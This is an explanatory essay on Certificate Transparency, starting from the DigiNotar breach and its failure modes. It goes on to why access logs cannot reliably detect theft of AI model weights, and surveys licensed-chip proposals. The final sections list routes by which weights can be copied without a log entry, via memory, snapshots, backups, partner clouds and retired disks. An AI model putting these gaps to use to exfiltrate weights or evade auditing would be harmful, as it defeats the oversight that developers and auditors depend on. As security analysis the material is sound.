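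They had missed a certificate for \*.google.com, which covers every Google subdomain. On 28 August a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome, which had an extra check for Google's own certificates. Browsers can check with an authority whether a certificate is still valid. By the time DigiNotar revoked this one, its server had returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't make this check.

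DigiNotar's own records could not account for this certificate. Fox-IT found its serial number in only one place on the servers, a deleted database file that the investigators recovered. The certificate software's log files listed 531 false certificates, but the investigators never found the certificates for 198 of those entries. They also found 236 serial numbers with no obvious connection to any log entry or recovered certificate. Some of these numbers may have come from software errors or abandoned requests. The log files did not include serial numbers, so nobody could check whether the 236 numbers belonged to the 198 entries.

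To protect the log files against tampering, the software numbered the entries in sequence and signed blocks of them. A DigiNotar employee ran the integrity check for every server, and all but two files passed. Two consecutive files from the server that issued government certificates were among those that passed. The first ends at 2:13 a.m. on 2 July, when someone, presumably the intruder, switched off the logging service. The second begins eight hours later, and neither file shows what the server did in between.

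Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that suspicious entries could support only tentative findings, and that their absence could not rule out unauthorised activity. The intruder might have backed up the database and logs, issued more certificates, and then restored the backup. The investigators could rule out false certificates for only one of DigiNotar's authorities, and they did so without relying on its logs. Its signing key needed a smartcard that had reportedly been in a vault throughout the break-in.

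Google knew which certificates it had requested, so it could have recognised the false one immediately, but it had no way to learn that the certificate existed. DigiNotar could have known about it, but the intruder controlled the machines that kept DigiNotar's records. Certificate Transparency puts the record in logs that the certificate authority does not run and that the domain's owner can check.

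### From application to browser check

The usual sequence has seven steps:

```
1  website   -> authority   domain name, public key, proof of control
2  authority -> logs        precertificate
3  logs      -> authority   one SCT from each log
4  authority -> website     final certificate with the SCTs inside it
5  website   -> browser     final certificate
6  browser                  checks the authority's signatures and the SCTs
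7  logs      -> monitor     all entries, including this one
```

The precertificate in step 2 lets the authority put the log's receipt, the signed certificate timestamp (SCT), inside the certificate. The SCT contains a signature over the certificate's contents, so adding it to a finished certificate would change the contents that the log signed. The authority therefore first signs a precertificate, which has the same domain name, public key and dates as the planned certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log signs those contents, and the authority copies the SCT into the final certificate. To check the SCT, a browser removes it and reconstructs what the log signed.

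An SCT identifies the log and gives the time of submission. By issuing one, the log operator promises to add the entry to its Merkle tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours. This lets the operator answer an authority immediately and build the tree in batches. Anyone may submit a certificate to a log. The operator does not check whether the authority was right to sign it, so a false certificate gets an SCT as easily as a genuine one.

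In step 6, the browser uses a list of recognised logs and their public keys, and does not contact any log. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate valid for up to 180 days to have embedded SCTs from two different logs, and one valid for longer to have them from three. At least two of the SCTs must come from logs with different operators. An SCT from a log that Chrome has since retired still counts if it was issued before then, but at least one of the certificate's SCTs must come from a log that is still in good standing. A website can also send SCTs separately while setting up the connection, in which case at least two must come from logs in good standing with different operators.

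Until version 148 in May 2026, Chrome accepted SCTs that arrived by a third route, along with the certificate authority's answer about whether the certificate was still valid. Fewer than one connection in ten million used this route (DeBlasio 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*).

The monitor in step 7 picks out the entries that name its customers' domains. A certificate alone doesn't show whether it is false, so each customer has to compare these entries with the certificates it requested. A precertificate is enough for this comparison, because it shows what the authority signed even if nobody sees the final certificate.

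If browsers had required SCTs in 2011, the intruder would have had to submit the \*.google.com certificate to public logs before using it. With a merge delay of one day, a monitor could have found a precertificate submitted on 10 July by the following day. Google would then have had almost three weeks to act before DigiNotar's server received its first query about the certificate on 30 July. The forum post did not appear until 28 August. Certificate Transparency limits how long a false certificate can go unnoticed but does not prevent anyone from issuing it, so an attacker who uses one as soon as it is ready can still deceive visitors until a monitor finds the entry and browsers stop accepting the certificate.

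### Why an authority submits its certificates

The steps before step 7 do not depend on the Merkle tree. The tree protects entries already in the log, but it does not give anyone a reason to submit one. If browsers accepted certificates without SCTs, the intruder at DigiNotar could have skipped the log, and the false certificate would have worked while every proof still verified. Because browsers refuse such certificates, an authority that skips the log produces a certificate that its customer cannot use, and an intruder who skips it gains little.

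Google makes the same distinction in its Chrome policy. An authority that issues a certificate without enough SCTs does not thereby break the rules of Chrome's root programme, which decides whose roots Chrome trusts, but the certificate fails to validate. This check does not require anyone to find unlogged certificates or punish those who issued them. Each browser applies it separately, at the point when a false certificate would do damage.

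The logs existed for several years before browsers generally required them. *Towards a Complete View of the Certificate Ecosystem* (VanderSloot, Amann and colleagues, 2016) examined their coverage during that period, when Chrome required SCTs only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. The researchers had no authoritative list of certificates to measure against, so they compared several partial sources, including traffic on monitored networks, scans of popular domains and of the IPv4 address space, the search engine Censys, and the Certificate Transparency logs themselves. None of these sources was complete, including the logs, so researchers had to combine them to get the fullest coverage.

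Comparing the logs with another source of certificates can reveal only those unlogged certificates that appear in the other source. A false certificate used against a few people would probably appear in neither. So even if the comparison had found nearly every certificate in the logs, the logs would have offered little protection against an attacker who chose not to log.

In April 2018 Chrome began to require SCTs for all newly issued certificates. Authorities adopted the system widely, and users saw few additional errors. Previously, a certificate still worked if nobody had submitted it to the logs, but now a new certificate without SCTs failed in Chrome, even if it was rare or a researcher's scan would have missed it.

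Firefox is a clearer example because it began using the same logs later. Its desktop version has enforced the requirement since release 135, in February 2025. transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency in Firefox* points to a test website that sends no SCTs, for which the new version shows an error page. The release changed whether Firefox accepted unlogged certificates, but not the logs or their proofs. Firefox takes its list of logs from Chrome's. Wilson (2026), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, confirmed that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, recognises the logs on that list but may disqualify any of them independently.

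Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required every authority with a root in Chrome's store to log each precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the corresponding certificate. Previously, Google only recommended logging precertificates and gave authorities 24 hours to do so. The policy still only recommends logging the final certificate as well, and its requirement does not clearly cover a final certificate that an authority signs without making a precertificate.

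DigiCert (2026), a large authority, responded by announcing that from 1 June it would log all its public web certificates, including those it issues for testing. Its customers can no longer opt out. DigiCert says the policy requires authorities to log both precertificates and final certificates, but the policy is less strict than that. Ending the opt-out matters mainly for software that does not check SCTs, because Chrome already rejected the certificates of customers who had opted out.

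Unlike the browser's refusal, this duty depends on the authority obeying it. Google can remove the root of an authority that breaks the rule, but only after it discovers the violation, and an intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar would ignore the rule. The duty can bring more certificates into the logs, but a monitor cannot infer from it that every certificate has been logged.

SCTs also make it harder to backdate certificates. An intruder who controls an authority's software can put any date in a certificate, so Fox-IT could not trust even certificates that appeared to predate the break-in. The log operator supplies the time in an SCT, so the authority cannot backdate an SCT without the operator's help. When Google phases out a root today, Chrome normally keeps accepting that root's certificates if their SCTs date from before a cut-off, and rejects later ones.

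### When a log breaks its promise

A browser that checks SCTs verifies that log operators have promised to add the certificate, but not that they have added it. A dishonest operator can sign an SCT and leave the certificate out of the log. The browser then accepts the certificate, but a monitor that reads the whole log won't find it. Treitz and Künnemann call this an omission attack. Someone who steals a log's signing key could do the same without the operator's knowledge.

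The browser could detect a simple omission by asking the log for an inclusion proof. Treitz and Künnemann compared Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave and report that none of them does this, although they found no documentation on this point for Edge. Browsers avoid these requests because they reveal to the log which website the user is visiting and take extra time. Even if a browser did ask for a proof, a dishonest log could use a split view to hide the entry from the monitor.

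Requiring two operators protects against one dishonest operator but not against two who collude, and an attacker can choose which two to work with. Treitz and Künnemann count seven trusted operators for Chrome and Firefox, which makes 21 possible pairs, and eight for Safari, which makes 28. Adding an operator makes the logs more robust against breakdowns but gives an attacker more partners to choose from. The lists overlap heavily, so a pair that can deceive one browser can probably deceive the others.

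An SCT is evidence against an operator that breaks its promise, but only if someone who holds it checks it against the log. In an attack, the only holders may be the attacker and a victim whose browser does not check. Treitz and Künnemann examined what this means for the whole system using Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. In their model, an attacker controls the network and may control some of the participants, but cannot break the hash functions or signatures.

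They asked whether, after a browser accepts a false certificate, the available checks identify every party responsible and accuse nobody who is innocent. They call this accountable authenticity. The answer depends on which participants are honest:

| Design | Honest monitor, dishonest logs possible | Honest monitor and honest logs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | No | Yes |
| With SCT auditing | Yes | Yes |
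| With gossiping of checkpoints | No | Yes |

Tamarin found the omission attack in plain Certificate Transparency with dishonest logs. A corrupt authority signs a false certificate and the browser accepts it, but the log operators hide the entry from the monitor, so the monitor has no evidence against the authority or the logs. Plain Certificate Transparency therefore moves trust from the authorities to the log operators. This is still an improvement, because an attacker must corrupt logs as well as an authority.

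SCT auditing gives the monitor another source of certificates. In Chrome, the browsers of users who opt in send a Google-run monitor a random selection of the SCTs and certificates they encounter. The monitor checks whether the logs contain the promised entries, and an entry still missing after the merge delay is evidence against the log. In the model, the monitor can also compare the reported certificate with what the website's owner requested, so it can detect a false certificate even if the logs hide the entry to protect the authority.

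With gossiping, browsers share checkpoints with a monitor instead of certificates. If a dishonest log uses a split view to hide a certificate from the monitor, the browser's checkpoint exposes the conflict, and the monitor can correctly blame the log. But the monitor has never seen the certificate, so it cannot tell whether it was false or which authority signed it. The log might even have deliberately created the conflict by hiding a legitimate certificate. Gossiping can therefore expose a dishonest log, but monitors still need honest logs to hold the authorities to account.

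These results apply to each certificate that a browser actually submits for auditing. If the chance of this is p, and an attacker presents false certificates n times to participating browsers, Treitz and Künnemann give the probability of at least one audit as:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

Suppose p is one in 10,000. An attacker who presents false certificates ten times then faces about a 0.1 percent chance of an audit. If participating browsers had seen the DigiNotar certificate once for each of the 298,140 addresses, at least one audit would have been almost certain. Random auditing is therefore much more likely to catch mass surveillance than an attack on a few people. If none of the victims has opted in, n is zero and random auditing poses no risk to the attacker. Firefox, Safari and Brave had no such auditing when Treitz and Künnemann examined them.

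Auditing also shifts trust to the monitor. A monitor can defeat the scheme by ignoring a false certificate it receives, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from a report that never arrived. Treitz and Künnemann tried having the monitor send signed receipts to the browser. In their model, these receipts made it possible to hold authorities, logs and monitors accountable even when all three could be corrupt. They present this as a demonstration, not a worked-out proposal. If browsers required a receipt before opening each page, browsing speed would depend on how quickly the monitor responded.

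### Adding the entry before signing the SCT

A log operator can accidentally break its promise to add a certificate. In the original design, a log can issue an SCT up to a day before it adds the entry. If the operator's server loses the submission in the meantime, the browser will accept a certificate that never reaches the tree.

Unlike older logs, newer ones add a certificate to the tree before returning its SCT. The software holds submissions for a short time, often about a second, adds them to the tree as a batch, and signs a new checkpoint. It then returns the SCTs, each of which includes the position of its entry in the log. The authority waits slightly longer, but if the log crashes before finishing these steps, the authority receives no SCT and therefore has reason to resubmit.

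Chrome began accepting these logs, which publish their trees in tiles, with version 134 in March 2025. At first, a certificate also needed at least one SCT from a log of the older kind, according to Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025). Chrome's current policy doesn't require this.

The new order closes the gap for honest operators, but a dishonest one can still sign an SCT with an invented position, and a browser that checks only the signature will accept it. The position makes the lie easier to expose, because an auditor who obtains the SCT can look up that entry in the log and doesn't have to wait a day before treating its absence as a fault.

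Merkle Tree Certificates, a planned successor, would put an inclusion proof in the certificate instead of relying on a separate promise. A browser could then verify that the certificate is in a signed tree, though it would still need assurance that monitors see the same tree. Google (2026) intends to invite existing log operators to help launch the first public certificates of this kind in early 2027. It plans to open a separate root store that accepts only these certificates in the third quarter of that year.

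### Where an unlogged certificate still works

DeBlasio notes that Chrome enforces its policy only for certificates that lead to a root it trusts by default. Many companies install their own root on employees' computers, either for internal websites or to inspect encrypted traffic, and Chrome accepts certificates under such a root without SCTs. This spares companies from publishing the names of their internal servers, but it also lets an attacker who installs a root on a victim's machine use unlogged certificates. Administrators can also use enterprise policies to exempt other certificates.

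Mail servers, command-line tools and many apps use the same certificates as browsers, but they check only the authority's signature and do not look for SCTs. On Apple's systems, apps get the SCT check automatically. On Android, Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* advises developers to use the built-in support in Android 16 and later, and not to enforce the requirement on earlier versions. An app may therefore accept an unlogged certificate that Chrome rejects on the same phone.

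Chrome stops enforcing the requirement if its newest list of logs is more than 70 days old. Logs open and close regularly, so a browser that kept enforcing it with an outdated list would eventually reject valid certificates whose SCTs came from newer logs. Google publishes a new list every day, and a browser normally receives it even between software updates. A machine that has been offline for months may accept an unlogged certificate until it receives a current list. An attacker with long-term control of a victim's network could try to cause this by blocking the updates, but this would take ten weeks and would also block security fixes, which the victim might notice.

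Another exception arose because some app developers used Chrome's list of logs without permission. They relied on software libraries that downloaded the list and checked SCTs against it, and several apps broke badly when Google made changes that Chrome needed. Google has now frozen the copies of the list that it sends to these libraries. As the logs on the frozen lists close, CAs will become unable to get suitable SCTs for new certificates. This affects certificates that expire from January 2027 onwards for the older version of the list, and from July 2027 onwards for the newer version.

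To keep apps working when their users cannot update them, Google is adding two "mimic" logs to the frozen lists. These have signing keys but record no certificates, and Google has published their private keys so that developers can produce the SCTs themselves. Attackers can do the same, and Google warns that any certificate can pass these libraries' checks without being in any log. DeBlasio (2026) confirmed in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, a discussion of the plan, that the mimics appear as logs only in the frozen lists, so Chrome does not accept their SCTs.

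A certificate can also be in the logs and go unnoticed. Most website owners rely on a monitoring service to search the logs for them. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) warns that a false certificate may go undetected if the service fails to return every certificate for a domain. Many services have claimed to return all known, unexpired certificates without giving customers a way to check. Owners can avoid this problem by downloading all the logs themselves, but few will do so, because authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day.

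### What a website owner can conclude

Suppose the owner of a domain has read every log that Chrome recognises, including the entries of logs that have since closed, and has found only certificates that she requested. She cannot conclude that no authority has signed a false certificate for her domain. One may be sitting unused on an intruder's disk, as some of DigiNotar's may have done. She can draw a narrower conclusion about the certificates that Chrome would accept:

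*If a certificate leads to a root that Chrome trusts by default, and an up-to-date Chrome with no enterprise exemption accepts it, then it carries SCTs from at least two log operators. If at least one of those operators kept its promise, the certificate or its precertificate is in a public log, or will be once the merge delay has passed.*

She can therefore rule out a false certificate that such a browser would accept, unless it was submitted too recently to appear in the logs or every operator that signed an SCT for it failed to add the entry. She could not detect the theft of her private key from the logs, because the thief would use her genuine certificate, which is already logged and which browsers will accept from anyone who holds the key.

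## Why a stolen copy of model weights needs no log entry

The website owner can rule out most false certificates because browsers refuse certificates that come without proof of submission to a log. Hicks lists the properties that researchers have proved for the logs themselves, and completeness is not among them. The same arrangement can bring another log close to completeness only under four conditions:

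- The event produces an object, such as a signed certificate.
- The object is worthless until somebody accepts it.
- Whoever accepts it is outside the control of the log's writer.
- Whoever accepts it first checks for proof of logging.

An engineer who reads a secret design on a screen creates no object that anyone could reject for lacking a log entry. A leaked customer list is an object, but a competitor can use it without anyone's approval. If the log's writer also controls the acceptor, it can accept unlogged objects, as when a warehouse manager who keeps the order log releases goods without an order. If the acceptor does not check for logging, as with the mail servers that ignore signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), an unlogged object works as well as a logged one. Even when all four conditions hold, the log may lack objects that nobody has tried to use.

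### The Go checksum database

A program written in Go, a programming language from Google, usually relies on modules, which are packages of code that other people publish. A file called go.sum lists a hash for each module version that a project uses, so the go command, the tool that downloads modules, notices if tomorrow's copy differs from today's. Originally, nothing protected the first download. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, designed a transparency log to hold the go.sum lines for all publicly available modules. Go has used this log, the checksum database, by default since version 1.13. If a public module version is missing from the project's go.sum file, the command does the following:

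```
1  ask the database about this module and version
2  receive the record, its number and a signed tree hash
3  check that the signed tree extends the last one this computer saw
4  check that the record is in the tree
5  compare the hash of the downloaded code with the record
   if any check fails, stop
```

Browsers accept a log operator's promise, but the go command verifies the inclusion proof itself. The module's author does not have to submit anything, because when a user first requests an unrecorded version, Go's checksum database tries to fetch the code and add a record before it answers. A malicious version that nobody has looked up may have no record, but no go command with default settings has accepted it through the database either.

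The command also stops if the database cannot supply a record. Cox and Valsorda explain that an attacker could otherwise block traffic to the database and make every module version appear genuine. A client that continues when it cannot reach the log does not meet the condition that the acceptor must check the log, at least against an attacker who controls the network.

The guarantee is narrow because Cox and Valsorda call a download correct if it is the same code everyone else gets. The log therefore records malicious code as readily as useful code. But an attacker who wants to give one victim different code must either add a second hash for the same version to the log, where anyone can find it, or show the victim a forked log indefinitely.

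Users can also bypass the check with a setting that exempts private modules or all modules, and the 2019 design includes an "insecure" option that reports a mismatch and continues. The command does not check the database for a version that go.sum already lists, so someone who can edit that file can insert the hash of an unlogged version. With some exceptions, the command requires a lookup when it downloads Go's own toolchain (the compiler and related programs), even if the user has switched the database off.

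The go command runs on the developer's computer, outside the control of module authors and anyone who tampers with the download. It is less independent of Google, whose Go team develops the command and runs the database.

### Software on Apple's servers

Apple's 2024 post *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar check for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone and go to Apple's servers instead. A user might worry that Apple or an intruder will secretly install software there that keeps copies of the requests. Apple therefore promised to publish a measurement of all the code on these servers, essentially a hash, in an append-only log.

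Before the phone sends a request, the server has to attest to its software by having its hardware sign measurements of that software. The phone encrypts the request and gives a server the decryption key only after checking for proof that the server's measurements match a release in the log. Unlisted software therefore can't be used to spy on requests, because a server running it can't decrypt them.

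Of these conditions, Apple meets independence least well. The user owns the phone, but Apple writes the phone's software, builds the servers and publishes the log. Apple relies on outside researchers to keep it honest and promises to give them the server software within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Phones may therefore accept a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it. The check also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware that signs the measurements.

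In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA processors. For components that could leak user data, attestation on these servers relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud machines. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

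Apple's log records software releases, not what data the software reads. Apple left general-purpose logging out of the original servers because such logs could leak users' data. The release log can list nearly all the software that phones have trusted without recording any access to data.

### Who relies on a weight-access entry?

The documentation for Trillian, Google's software for running transparency logs, describes a framework for designing such systems called the *Claimant Model*. A claimant makes a claim. A believer relies on the claim to take an action it would not take if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts on false claims, for example by removing a certificate authority from a browser's list.

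In the table below, the columns for certificates and Go modules follow transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*. The last column applies the same roles to the company's access log.

| Role | Web certificate | Go module | Weight-access entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | Module proxy | Storage software |
| Claim | I may issue this certificate for this domain | I will return only this hash for this version | This account read this file at this time |
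| Believer | Browser | The go command | Perhaps the auditor |
| Action | Opens an encrypted connection | Trusts the downloaded code | Signs a report |
| Verifier | Domain owner | Anyone | The account's owner |

An auditor can conclude from a log entry that a particular read took place, but to sign a report that nobody stole the weights, she needs assurance that the log lists every read. No single entry provides this, and neither does the operator's signature on a checkpoint, which certifies only that the log is consistent with earlier checkpoints and that its entries are permanent and discoverable.

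According to Trillian's documentation, the purpose of a log is to ensure that an honest verifier eventually checks every claim that an honest believer relies on. A thief is not a believer, because using the weights does not require a log entry to be true or even to exist. An unlogged theft does not violate the guarantee, because nobody relied on a claim. The documentation also excludes cases where people "just want to write to a log", which is close to what the company does with its access log.

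An engineer is best placed to verify the log entries for his own account. If an intruder uses the account, the engineer can look at the entries and say that he did not make those reads. But if the engineer is the thief, he has the most reason to lie about the entries.

transparency.dev compares transparency logs to a shop's security cameras, which "record everything that happens". A camera films a thief who walks past it, whether or not he wants a record. A log contains only what somebody submits. The comparison works better for certificates, because attackers need browsers to accept their certificates and so have a reason to submit them.

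### A stolen website key

A thief who copies model weights is like an attacker who copies a website's private key and uses it with the site's genuine certificate. The stolen key lets the attacker prove to a browser that the certificate belongs to him.

The owner sees nothing unusual in the logs because Certificate Transparency records certificates that are issued, and the theft did not involve issuing one. The logs are still accurate, since the authority was authorised to certify this key for this domain, and no log operator has broken a promise.

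A stolen signing key differs from a stolen copy of model weights because the thief may need a log entry to use it. transparency.dev gives the example of a phone maker whose key for signing software updates has been stolen. The thief has to sign a malicious update to profit from the key. If phones install only logged updates, that update appears in the log, and the company can infer from an update it never made that someone else has its key. The log still has no entry for the theft itself, only for what the thief signs with the key.

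A thief who steals a website's key uses it to answer a challenge in each connection, and nobody requires those answers to be in a log. Stolen model weights are similar, because people can use the text, code or images they produce without any proof that the model's operator had a right to run it.

A website owner whose private key is stolen is better off than the owner of stolen model weights. The thief needs browsers to accept the site's certificate each time the key is used. Browsers refuse the certificate once it expires, and the owner can have it revoked earlier, although not every client checks for that. A copy of the weights has no expiry date and works for as long as the thief has a machine to run it.

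### The thief's own machine

Copying the weights produces an object, but the other conditions are not met. The thief can load the files onto his own hardware and run the model without anyone else having to accept them, so nobody independent of the company checks for proof of logging.

Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* notes that the framework has little to offer where a believer accepts claims from anyone, and gives unsigned software as an example. Ordinary AI processors are an extreme case, because they multiply whatever numbers their owner loads, with no information about where they came from.

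Requiring a proof that covers only the file would not stop a thief from running stolen weights. Suppose the company entered a hash of its weights in a public log, and every computer required an inclusion proof for that hash before running them. The thief could supply the company's own proof because his copy is identical to the original, just as an attacker can present a website's genuine certificate. To stop him, the proof would have to establish who may run the weights, or on which machine.

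A thief who rents computers does have to deal with a cloud provider, which could act as a relying party. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates identity checks on cloud customers as feasible in the near term. Ansari also reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But a thief with finished weights doesn't need to train anything, and a provider can't tell whose model a customer is running just from knowing that the customer is running one. If one provider turns the thief away, he can also split the work among several others or buy his own hardware.

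### Chips that refuse to run without a licence

Chip makers could supply the missing relying party by building AI processors that run a model only if it has a signed licence. If every AI processor worked this way, and the authority that signs licences entered each one in a public log, a thief could not run stolen weights without applying for a licence and leaving an entry in the log.

Unlike a web browser, which rejects false certificates to protect its user, the chip would have to block its own user, who has the machine in his building and can take it apart.

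*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip designed with this kind of attacker in mind. The chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. When the chip powers on, each block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to an authority, which returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, then lowers it by one for each operation and stops at zero. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

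Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. One copy of a large model runs on far fewer chips, so a thief might unlock enough of them to use the weights even if the design met its goal.

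A more basic problem is that Petrie's licence permits any computation, regardless of the model. A thief could load stolen weights onto a licensed chip, and a log of all licences would show only that someone had permission to use the chip.

Other proposals attach conditions to the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests time-limited licences for particular actions, such as very large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a budget of operations for each chip, intended to stop training runs above a certain size. An authority would have to renew the budget, which would work even without a network connection. But the thief already has a trained model, and running it takes much less computation than training it did, so the budget would probably leave him enough operations to run it.

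*Resourced Authority* (2026) comes closer to what the auditor needs. It describes a signed licence that names a model, a budget and a time window, and a chip that enforces the budget each time it runs the model. If the authority logged these licences, a monitor could look for licences for the company's model that the company had not requested.

### Altered weights, existing chips and other manufacturers

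A licence that names a model helps only if the chip can identify the model it is running. The obvious identifier is a hash of the weights, but the hash changes completely if the thief alters one number out of billions. If chips block only models on a list of stolen ones, his altered copy will run. If chips run only models on a list of licensed ones, they will block his copy, but they will also block any model that an honest researcher has adjusted until the authority approves the new version. The thief could also apply to license his altered copy as a new model, and the authority would need a reliable way to tell that it derives from the company's.

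The chip would also need to have access to enough of the model to identify it. Operators usually spread a large model across many chips, and each chip performs similar multiplications whichever model it is running. One of the designs Ansari compares adds a processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor every instruction and data transfer. That processor could at least inspect weights as they arrive, but nobody has established how much it would slow the chip down.

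Existing chips are another obstacle, because Petrie's security blocks have to be part of the circuit from the start. He had earlier proposed a version that would run in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and use security hardware that chips already have. It would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat with a physical attack, and someone who plans to run stolen weights has good reason to refuse the update. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to remain in use for a long time, which would leave a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity outside any such scheme.

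Every important manufacturer would also have to take part, since the thief needs only one source of unrestricted chips. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, this would probably require regulation or a treaty. Ansari surveys 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that enforcement built into chips is among the least mature. For on-chip metering, which a licence with a budget would need, he cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread enough. Such schemes are practical only while a few firms dominate chip manufacturing, and Ansari warns that this period may not last much longer than the development work.

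He also argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves visible signs, as in nuclear inspections. This is reasonable for a declared data centre that has agreed to inspections, but it would not help against a thief who keeps his machines secret.

US legislators are working on a narrower problem, chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill did not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional committee's press release, reported that it did require location verification. The two reports may be compatible if companies can verify locations without new technology in the chip.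 But in December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also described the bills then before Congress as requiring location trackers on some chips.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. Even if the act does require trackers, knowing which country a chip is in would not reveal which weights its owner has loaded.

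A company can create a relying party without new chips by encrypting the weights and having the keyholders require proof of logging before they release the decryption key. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes such a scheme, called transparent decryption. The check happens before anyone has usable weights, so it cannot control copies made after decryption.

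## Ways weights can be copied without leaving an entry

A thief needs no log entry to use a copy of the weights, so the company's access log can expose him only if it records the moment when he makes the copy. The storage software writes an entry when someone opens a weight file through it. By the time a model is in service, though, its weights are also in many places that this software does not control:

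```
training machines -> main storage -> serving machines -> accelerator memory
                          |
                          +-> snapshots and backups
                          |
                          +-> a partner's cloud
```

### From training to a partner's cloud

During training, the weights occupy the memory of many accelerators, the processors that do a model's arithmetic. The training program regularly saves a copy to main storage so that a breakdown does not destroy weeks of work. Engineers call these copies checkpoints, which are unrelated to the signed checkpoints of a log. A program that saves every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 copies unless it deletes the old ones, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. Researchers on the project and administrators of the training machines can usually read these copies. The storage software can record each save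 and each later read. For example, an entry might show that the training program's account wrote a certain file at 3 a.m.

The finished weights stay in main storage, where researchers and testing programs read them. An access log works best at this stage because people and programs normally reach the files through the storage software.

Each serving machine runs a program that loads the model's weights file through a service account. That account belongs to the program rather than a person, so the log entry does not identify the engineers who can log in to the machine. The machine may also keep a copy of the file on its own disk so that it can restart faster. If someone reads that copy, only the machine's operating system could log the read, and only if the company has configured it to.

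The loading program then copies the weights into the accelerators' memory. Frontier models take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Holding one terabyte takes at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The storage software has no part in this step or anything afterwards. If a machine starts on 1 March and runs all month, the log contains one read for it, although the weights were in its memory for 31 days.

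Backup programs use their own account to copy main storage to a second system. The main storage log shows that account reading everything, as it does every night. The second system's administrators can restore the weights from the backup, and any record of that will be in the second system's log, which the auditor may not have asked to see.

Finally, the company may let a partner, such as a cloud provider that sells access to the model, run it. RAND counts this as one of five environments in which developers have to protect weights, along with training, research, internal use and the public interface. The company's log can show that the weights went to the partner. After that, the partner's software writes the entries, and the partner's staff decide what that software records.

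### Memory on a machine that loaded the weights properly

Anyone who controls a serving machine may be able to read the weights from its memory without opening the weight file. This includes administrators, engineers with debugging rights, and intruders who have taken over the serving program. Some systems also save a program's memory to a file when it crashes, so that engineers can find the fault, and that file can include the weights. In either case, the access log shows only the original load, which was legitimate.

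The auditor can still use the load entries to identify which machines held the weights. She can then ask for other records about those machines, such as who logged in and how much data left them.

Companies can also reduce the number of people who can copy weights from memory. RAND points out that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights. A researcher testing a model's answers, for example, needs only an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. But the program behind the interface still has the weights in memory, so its administrators remain a risk. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory while a program is using it, can protect the weights from some of these administrators.

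### Snapshots, replicas, caches and retired disks

Storage systems routinely copy data, mostly to protect it. A replica is a duplicate that the system keeps up to date automatically. A snapshot preserves a whole disk as it was at one moment, and a cache is a temporary copy kept close to the program that needs it. These mechanisms generally copy a weight file like any other data.

Suppose main storage keeps three replicas of each file and 30 daily snapshots, and 200 serving machines each have a cached copy. The full weights are then available in 233 places, even if the snapshots share most of their disk space. Requests to main storage go through the logging software whichever replica answers, but the 230 snapshots and cached copies need their own logging.

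Some of these copies do leave an entry, but it is easy to miss. When someone creates a snapshot, the entry may name the disk and the account but not the files on the disk, so an auditor searching the log for the weight file's name will not find the entry. Restoring the snapshot can then put the file on a machine where nobody has turned on logging. Replication is even less visible because it usually happens inside the storage system, with no user request for the software to record.

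Weights can also leave on a disk that a technician removes because it has failed or become too old. The company's evidence of where the disk went is an inventory record, if there is one. Whoever finds the disk has as good a source of the weights as the original, unless the data is encrypted and they lack the key.

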